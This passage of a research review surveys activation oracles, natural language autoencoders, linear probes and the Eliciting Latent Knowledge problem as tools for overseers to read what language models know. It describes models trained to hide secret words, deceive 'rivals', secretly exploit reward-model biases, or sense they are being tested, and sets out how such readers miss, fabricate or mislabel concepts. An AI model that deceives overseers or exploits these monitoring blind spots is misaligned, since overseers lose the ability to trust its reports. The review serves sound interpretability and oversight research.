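Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, then used the oracles on activations from fine-tuned copies.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA learns without questions or answers. In the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one language model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ, which should be close to the original activation h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

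FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over activations and h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect.

Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE kept rising.

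The main training is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and each earns a higher reward the closer its reconstruction comes to the original. The reward does not depend on whether a description is true or readable. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those that earned high rewards, while the reconstructor learns to reconstruct activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

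### A larger function class that is harder to describe

An oracle or a verbaliser passes the activation through dozens of nonlinear layers, so in principle it can decode information that a linear probe cannot, such as the product of two features. An oracle can also combine activations from many tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count possible access to nonlinear information as an advantage over probes and sparse autoencoders.

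It is much harder to establish what a language model that reads activations can't do than what a linear probe can't do. Linear probes are simple enough that Belrose and colleagues could prove exactly when all of them fail. With an oracle, the overseer puts questions to a network whose weights are already fixed, instead of fitting a new function for each property. The overseer can extract whatever some wording of some question brings out, but nobody can list the functions those wordings produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA takes no question, so the overseer gets one fixed way of describing activations.

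A reader of this kind can therefore miss a fact that a linear probe would find, even though its architecture could compute far more than the probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that models may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger.

The extra power of verbalisers creates the problem that Barez and colleagues raised about complex probes. A verbaliser could infer something that the target model never computed, and an overseer has no way to tell which part of the activation led to a given claim.

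### Recovering secrets that are not in the text

The best tests use information that the prompt does not contain. In one test, based on the party game Taboo, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give the user clues to a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The fine-tuning data did not contain the word either. The researchers asked each model for its secret, collected activations while it gave a harmless reply, and then asked an oracle trained on the original Gemma one direct question.

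The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the model's internals. On another task, the target received an encoded instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other method that used internals. The strongest method that did not use activations was to start a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. Oracles matched or beat this method on two of three tasks and did worse on the third.

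Facts about invented people were harder to recover. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Some of the failures may stem from the fine-tuned models, which answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions. The activations for a name may therefore not hold the facts robustly.

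NLAs have been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

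The researchers also tested whether the model used the information in a description. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence that the model used the information than a plausible description alone.

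### How an oracle can lose a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the suspect model itself made the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on identical questions and answers, varying only the model that supplied the activations.

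| Source of the oracle's training activations | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| The model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These results are for models that gave the user clues and were fine-tuned only on the game. That narrow training may partly explain why the scores are so much higher than the 21% for Gemma, since 90% of Gemma's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse requests for the secret, and the gaps between the oracles were smaller.

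The loss was mostly confined to one word. An oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" could still read "moon" from other models. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a single model to hide both words, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's activations at layer 33 identified which of the five words the target was hiding far more often than chance, although the oracle's output layer often ranked that word low. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that similar probes on the target models may partly identify the fine-tuned copy rather than the word itself. Their intervention gives stronger evidence, because removing the oracle's extra weights from only layers 18 to 23 made the probability of the right word recover more than removing them from any other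 range of layers.

They don't establish why this happens, but there is a natural explanation. If a trace of "leaf" is present in every training activation, it carries no information about the answers, which differ from one example to the next. Preserving the trace then doesn't reduce the training loss, and cancelling it may. Training could have a similar effect on an NLA, because the reconstructor can learn to add any component that all the activations share, even if the description doesn't mention it.

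The experiment covers one base model and five words, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are. But it shows that an oracle's failure to report a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. An auditor who has the original model would do better to train the oracle on that model and test it on copies with known secrets before relying on it.

### Answers that come from the text or from the reader

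An oracle can also answer correctly without using privileged information, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) define as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, they tested whether standard benchmarks for models that read activations require such information.

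The benchmark questions cover simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained readers to answer them from activations, using an earlier version of the oracle method. They also gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the text of the prompt and question. With Llama 3.1, both approaches averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68% and the reader 61%. A good score on these questions therefore does not show that the reader recovered anything about the target model beyond its input.

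To examine how a reader might manage this, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This method got 82% right on currencies, compared with 79% for the activation reader, and 76% on which sport an athlete plays, compared with 84%. A reader could therefore do most of the task by recovering the text and answering from its own memory, though this does not prove that the readers worked that way.

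When Li and colleagues gave the reader model knowledge that the target model lacked, the reader tended to fabricate answers from that knowledge. An overseer who asked what the target believed could therefore get the reader's belief instead.

This objection applies less to the secret-word and biography tests. Those facts came from fine-tuning that the oracle never had, so it could not have recalled them from its own training. An overseer can also learn more about such facts from activations than from the text, because the facts depend on weights the overseer does not know.

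A newer benchmark, WorkspaceBench, tests whether intermediate steps in a model's reasoning can be recovered. For example, a model that completes a sentence about the element with atomic number 26 by writing "Fe" has presumably worked out "iron" first. Kevin Denamganaï reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs recovered much of this content, but that a language model reading only the prompt also did well. Nearly every NLA description in the benchmark contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

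### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Denamganaï proves that a description can be inaccurate even when another model can rebuild the activation from it.

Let AV(h) be the verbaliser's description of an activation h, and let AR be the reconstructor. Take any one-to-one relabelling σ of the possible descriptions, so that every text becomes some other text and no two become the same. For example, σ could exchange the words "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Now build a new NLA whose verbaliser writes σ(AV(h)), and whose reconstructor first undoes the relabelling. Its output is

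AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)).

The rebuilt vector is exactly the same as before for every activation, so any score that depends only on the original and rebuilt vectors is also the same. But an overseer who believes the new descriptions will think a conversation about trademarks is about copyright.

A second result is that an overseer scores the same whether it reads the relabelled descriptions in the ordinary way or the original ones with the meanings switched. So if an overseer's judgements depend on what the words mean, some NLAs will mislead it more than others with the same reconstruction score. Even the highest reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the descriptions are true in plain English.

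The proof shows that misleading NLAs exist, not that training produces them. The warm start seems to keep the vocabulary fairly normal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. In Denamganaï's version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only about 2% of the way towards the reconstruction from an unrelated description. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% of the way, and these paraphrases couldn't be identified from their wording.

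A description in ordinary words can still be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and warm-started another on false descriptions written by Claude. They then had Claude judge the claims each NLA made about new texts.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
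| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one's descriptions contained about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other's. Reinforcement learning improved the ordinary NLA's reconstruction but made its descriptions less accurate.

This may be partly because a few correct details carry most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA with only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, and it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to interpret.

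Training does remove some useless content. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

### Which claims can an overseer believe?

Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are plausible far more often than those from the NLAs that Zhang and Turner trained. They report that 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the much less accurate Qwen NLA. Invented details tend to be related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage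 did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more often true. They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. All of these checks concern claims about the input text. Nobody has shown that they work equally well for claims about what the model plans or believes, which usually can't be compared with anything.

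Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help someone choose between competing accounts. For 96 real conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. Another language model, standing in for the overseer, had to pick the true statement using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

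A clever judge can sometimes guess the true statement from the options alone. Denamganaï therefore also gave the judge a description from the wrong conversation, and used that score as a floor. The gain is

(score − floor) / (1 − floor).

The judge scored 0.615 using the Qwen NLA's descriptions, against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 99.7%, partly by design, because an earlier filter had discarded false statements that a model reading the conversation failed to reject. When the judge only had to tell which conversation a statement came from, the NLA descriptions gave gains of 73% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma. The descriptions therefore conveyed a conversation's topic much better than they conveyed which statements about it were true.

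An overseer can learn facts like these by reading the conversation. NLAs would be more valuable if they could reveal things an overseer can't learn that way.

### A hint that the descriptions leave out

Denamganaï's second experiment tests one such fact, whether a hint caused the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, which covers hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of four hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code and a message about unauthorised access.

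Suppose the model answers B without a hint, and D when a professor favours D. The hint evidently changed the answer. In the matching control, the professor favours B and the model still answers B, so the hint made no difference. In both transcripts, the model gives the letter the hint names. Only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases, and no reader received it.

Denamganaï trained linear probes to separate them using the activation just before the answer letter, and compared the probes with the NLA's descriptions of the same activations.

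| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC on MMLU | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probe AUROC on WMDP | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| NLA descriptions that mention a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |

The descriptions covered the question, its topic and that an answer was due. Judges read them to decide whether the hint had caused the answer, and none gained more than 8% over its floor. The judges could not even tell which of the four hints the prompt contained.

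A probe could score well just by detecting that the model recognises a wrong answer, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints in the controls pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. Checking only whether the hinted option is wrong gives an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen's MMLU questions. Denamganaï therefore tested Qwen's probe on questions where the model's own answer was wrong too. It scored 0.84, but on only 14 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.96. The scores for Qwen's probe are also somewhat optimistic because its token position was chosen as the best of nine. And the probe may detect something that accompanies being swayed, such as low confidence, even if the activation doesn't represent the hint's influence itself.

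The comparison also puts the NLA at a disadvantage, because the probe had labelled examples of exactly this distinction, whereas the NLA had to describe a whole activation without being told what to look for. When Denamganaï took activations from the last token of the hint, the descriptions reflected the hint's content, but equally so whether or not the hint changed the answer. An overseer reading descriptions from several positions might have learned that there was a hint, but not whether it changed the answer.

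Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle, only on Gemma, and it did no better. This is weak evidence about how well oracles could do, because the only prompt was "Describe this text", which was not among the oracle's training questions and did not ask about the hint. The activations also came from layer 32, while the oracle had trained on layers 12, 24 and 36. The unfamiliar layer may not be the main problem, though, since in the earlier experiment with true and false statements, using layer 24 lowered the oracle's gain from 19% to 8% even though the oracle had trained on that layer. The obvious next test is to ask an oracle directly whether a hint changed the answer.

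### Confidence, and attempts at better oracles

An overseer could tolerate frequent errors if the reader marked its uncertain answers. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often do not, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracles with blind spots were often still confident when they gave the wrong word.

A score based on descriptions is not necessarily a probability either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it did not say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never voiced a suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it should if the method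 works. But a rate of 20% does not mean that the model put the chance of a test at 20%, and sampling more tokens could raise the rate. On one evaluation, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model openly said it suspected a test in more responses than the method flagged.

Attempts to train better oracles in 2026 had mixed results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalisers from different stages of NLA training and trained them to answer questions. All of them did better than an oracle with no earlier practice at reading activations, but further NLA training did not reliably help. Practice at predicting the preceding text was often about as effective and took less compute. But after two or three million examples of this practice, some oracles produced an attempted reconstruction of the text instead of answering the question.

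These oracles also confidently invented explanations. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a query about electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to spot in oracles than in NLAs, because an oracle can build a plausible story from the question. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether the target model represents the user as Russian, it may just be following the suggestion. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is better evidence, but an overseer cannot make an NLA address a particular question.

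Slava Chalnev independently developed a method similar to the NLA and found the same gap between reconstruction and usefulness. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### Do these readers help an auditing agent?

A language model that reads activations could make many errors and still be useful to an investigator who checks its suggestions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a model organism, a model deliberately given a known hidden trait. Their version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.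 An AI agent then had to investigate the model and discover its underlying motive.

Agents with an NLA could find the motive just by talking to the model and reading descriptions of its activations, without the training data that earlier successes had depended on. A typical agent noticed an odd habit, ran the NLA on the response and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

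However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

Results on AuditBench, a broader benchmark of 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, are less favourable. According to Denamganaï's summary, agents did better with well-designed tools for questioning a model from the outside than with tools that read its internals, including activation oracles. Some tools that worked when tested alone also failed once an agent had to use them. This is to be expected of activation readers that are often wrong, because the agent has to decide where to apply them, what to ask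 and which answers to pursue. The compute required makes those decisions harder. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

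## Can an overseer train a reader for facts it cannot check?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers already knew the answer. They had chosen the secret word or planted the hidden motive, so they could label training examples correctly, or at least check what the reader reported. An overseer most needs a reader when nobody can supply the answer, for example when a model has written code that no engineer fully understands. The overseer has to train the reader on questions people can answer and hope it also works on questions they can't.

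Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and the name is often shortened to ELK. They wanted a way to train a model to report what it knows, regardless of how training had shaped its internals. Knowledge is latent here when the model has it but the overseer cannot observe it.

### The vault and its two readers

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A predictor network in the system takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room. The predicted footage would still show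 a diamond, so people would approve.

To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense encode that someone would tamper with the camera. The overseer therefore trains a reader on the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples are situations simple enough for people to label confidently, including some with obvious tampering.

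Christiano and colleagues describe two readers that training could produce. The *direct translator* finds how the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
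|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera, then takes it | A diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

The two readers give the same answers on every example that people can label, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes.

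The activations contain the information, and the direct translator can extract it, but it is uncertain whether training finds that reader. Enlarging the function class doesn't settle this, because the larger class still contains the human simulator. A very small class might exclude it, since a linear probe cannot work out what someone would conclude from a video. But a linear probe could still find the wrong property if the model had already computed what people would believe. Language models may well compute those beliefs, since they learn from human writing. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online comparison of about 1,500 linear probes, names this as a drawback of labels, which push a probe towards what people would call correct.

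### Better labels

One remedy is to add training cases that would fool most people but that someone can still label correctly. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive colleagues who watch the footage, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while the watchers check three others and conclude nothing is wrong. A reader that simulated the watchers would get this case wrong.

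A reader that simulated a more thorough person, one who checked all hundred flaws, would answer correctly and fit the new labels as well as the direct translator does. But it would still fail if the AI system exploited a physical effect that no person understands.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects so that people can label more of them. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network may learn some things through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights step by step, far more easily than any assistant could discover and explain them. If people instead tried to adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, they might find no component that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then they would not know how to use it to label anything. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch and consider it a central difficulty of the problem.

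### Three penalties and how each could fail

If both readers fit the labels equally well, the overseer could favour one of them by adding a penalty to the training loss. Training should then end with whichever reader has the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small but the human simulator when it is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas the direct translator only has to specify where the predictor stores each concept. However, the human simulator's complexity, H, stays the same as the predictor grows, while the direct translator's complexity, T(n) for a predictor of size n, may keep rising. A predictor that represented the world as rigid bodies might be easy to translate. One that represented it as atoms or quantum fields would need a much longer chain of definitions to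 get from its variables to "there are two people in the room". Once T(n) exceeds H, the penalty favours the human simulator.

A penalty on computation time has a better chance. The predictor has already inferred what happens, and the direct translator can reuse the result, whereas the human simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. The penalty fails if that reasoning takes fairly little computation on the training questions. The human simulator's computation is then fixed, while the direct translator may have to consult a great many variables to look up an answer in a predictor with, say, ten trillion of them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to keep the direct translator faster.

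"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising readers that depend on results the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond.

Their counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are bound to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undetermined. A reader could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut would give the right answers sooner on ordinary training examples, so the penalty would favor it, but it would also answer "safe" when the careful thief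 takes the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for new proposals. One idea in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so the overseer rewards readers whose answers differ. But a reader could also earn this reward by changing its answer based on an irrelevant detail.

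All of these counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues had a "builder" propose a method and a "breaker" look for any conceivable case in which it fails, so they rejected methods that might work well on real language models. They chose this standard because they feared that a method suited to current systems would fail with little warning soon after systems surpassed people. Cryptographic results rule out a method guaranteed to work for every possible network, so any solution has to rely on some property of the networks that training produces.

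### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. A system that always gives that guess is an *evaluation simulator*, or a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

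Suppose an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training programs, but would miss some subtle bugs in others. On the training programs, a system that reports whether the code is correct gives the same answers as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. If training depends only on behaviour and doesn't otherwise favour one system over the other, it may produce either. They differ only on programs whose bugs the engineer would miss, which are the ones the engineer needs help with.

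The result is stronger if the engineer does make mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern. Matching the engineer's judgments then earns more reward than being right, so every sufficiently capable system becomes an evaluation simulator.

If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that the wrong system is possible. Real training tends to find some functions more readily than others, and the theorem does not establish which of the two systems it would find. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, including penalties on a system's internal computation. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to supply feedback. Their proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so an ontology mismatch would be an additional problem.

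### One label with two meanings

Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows this ambiguity in actual language models. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. Answers to allies represent the cases an overseer can check, because they are known to be true, while answers to rivals represent the cases the overseer cannot check.

For each trial, let t be the true bit and p the answer that the game prescribes. On ally trials, p = t. On rival trials, p = 1 − t. A linear probe trained on N ally trials to predict the true bit has weights w and a constant b that minimise

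loss(w·x₁ + b, t₁) + … + loss(w·x_N + b, t_N),

where x₁ to x_N are the activations. A probe trained on the same trials to predict the prescribed answer minimises the same sum with p in place of t. Since p and t are equal on every ally trial, the two sums are identical, and so are the resulting probes. There is only one probe, and the training data fit both descriptions of it perfectly. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

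On rival trials, the two descriptions make opposite predictions. The AUROC for the true bit is the share of pairs in which a trial with t = 1 scores higher than a trial with t = 0. Every rival trial with t = 1 has p = 0, and every rival trial with t = 0 has p = 1. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is therefore the share of the same pairs in which the t = 0 trial scores higher. Counting a tie as half for each,

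AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with t = 1 score 0.1 and 0.4, and three with t = 0 score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Pairing each t = 1 trial with each t = 0 trial gives six pairs, and the t = 1 trial scores higher in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3). The AUROC is therefore 1/6 for the true bit and 5/6 for the prescribed answer.

On Gemma-2-9B's rival trials, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the true bit and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The model gave the prescribed answer on every rival trial, so the experiment cannot show whether the probe detects the prescribed answer or the answer the model gave.

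The equation holds for any ally-trained probe, so it does not determine which property a given probe follows. In five reward-trained models that deceived rivals almost every time, the ally-trained probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056 for the true bit at the last layer. It scored 0.815 and 0.969 in two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. One of these two was a Llama model that differed from one of the five only in its training settings, such as the step size.

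Training on allies and rivals together removes the ambiguity, because a probe that outputs the prescribed answer is now wrong on every rival trial. The probe also cannot compute the true bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum can compute this exclusive-or. The probe trained on both contexts still scored 1.000 on all of these models, so it must have used some other trace of the bit.

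In the simplest form of the game, the symbol the model writes is a third candidate. Jayabahu removed this candidate by giving the model a new code on each trial, such as "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1", so that the letter had no consistent relation to the bit.

The successful probe had more training data than the ally-trained one, including correct labels for rival trials. The vault's overseer has no such labels for cases where the camera is misleading. The probe may also just read a bit that the model copied forward from the prompt. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, a probe trained on both contexts still scored 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 when tested on prompts with new wording, but none of the models in that version reliably deceived rivals.

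### How far two labels overlap

Perfect aliasing is an extreme case, and an overseer can sometimes measure how close a dataset comes to it. Researchers often train lie detectors by telling a model to be honest in half of the prompts and deceptive in the other half, then using the instruction as the label. Let h be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d the share under the deceptive one. The label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" on a fraction

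½[(1 − h) + d]

of the examples. One Llama model in Jayabahu's game lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of trials. A Gemma model obeyed both instructions every time, which made the labels identical.

To find out whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie, the overseer needs examples where the two labels differ. A more obedient model makes this harder because it produces fewer such examples. Collecting 25 of them takes about 500 trials if the labels agree 95% of the time, about 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time, and is impossible if they always agree.

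Adding the right training examples can separate two properties that are mixed together in a narrower dataset. Jayabahu cites a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements separated the two. The researchers could do this because people can easily label negated statements as true or false.

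### Refitted and frozen probes

Overseers often want to know whether a model represents something differently after a change, such as a new prompt or further training. They can train a new probe after the change or keep using the old one. Jayabahu compared these options on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and using 15 system prompts that told it how to treat rivals. The prompts ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand that the model lie to every rival.

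When Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials for each prompt, the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a reference prompt and applied unchanged to the other 14, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000. This suggests that the very low scores came from retraining the probe rather than from some prompts reversing the model's representation of the truth.

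The largest difference came from the most forceful prompt, where the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the rival trials and the refitted probe scored 0.080, ranking nearly all of them backwards. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so an overseer with only ally data would have had no grounds for choosing between them. Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread in scores. Under two of the prompts, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

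Freezing a probe is not always safer than refitting it. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both contexts in the game that states the bit, without changing them, to the game in which the model must infer it. On a reward-trained Gemma model, their score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe may score low because the model now stores the information in a different form, and a refitted probe may score low because training found a different property. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores before concluding that a representation has changed.

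### Looking for truth without labels

One early response to the ELK report was to train a reader without human labels, so that it would have no human mistakes to copy. Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Each question appears twice, once with "true" added as the answer and once with "false". The method trains a linear probe so that its probabilities for the two versions add up to about 1, as they should if exactly one version is correct. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the training loss rewards confidence as well.

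A probe that gives 0.9 to one version and 0.1 to the other meets both requirements, and so does one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The method therefore finds a direction without identifying which end means "true", so researchers use a few labelled examples to decide.

Properties other than truth also behave this way. A person with a firm opinion accepts one version and rejects the other, so a probe for that person's beliefs would pass the same test, as would the human simulator. According to Jayabahu's summary of the later debate, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that consistency-based methods can pick out features other than knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann argued the same year that the existing lie-detection probes failed to generalise and probably did not measure what a model believes.

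Mallen and colleagues also question how much of the success comes from the method itself. They report Fabien Roger's earlier finding that some probes with random weights could reach a high AUROC once their sign had been chosen using labelled examples. They therefore used random probes as a baseline in their own tests.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Those tests measured whether probes trained on cases people can check also work on cases people can't. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, counting addition of small numbers as easy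 and addition of large numbers as hard.

They trained linear probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. To judge the results, they calculated

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On the hard questions, the floor, which was the score of a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, which was the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice, averaged 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for the "true" and "false" versions of each question, scored 0.79 and recovered about three-quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of it.

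The models evidently still encoded the correct answer linearly while giving a wrong one. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost as high as the 0.867 for Alice's. But results for individual tasks varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for judging the sentiment of reviews and only 40% for a set of science questions.

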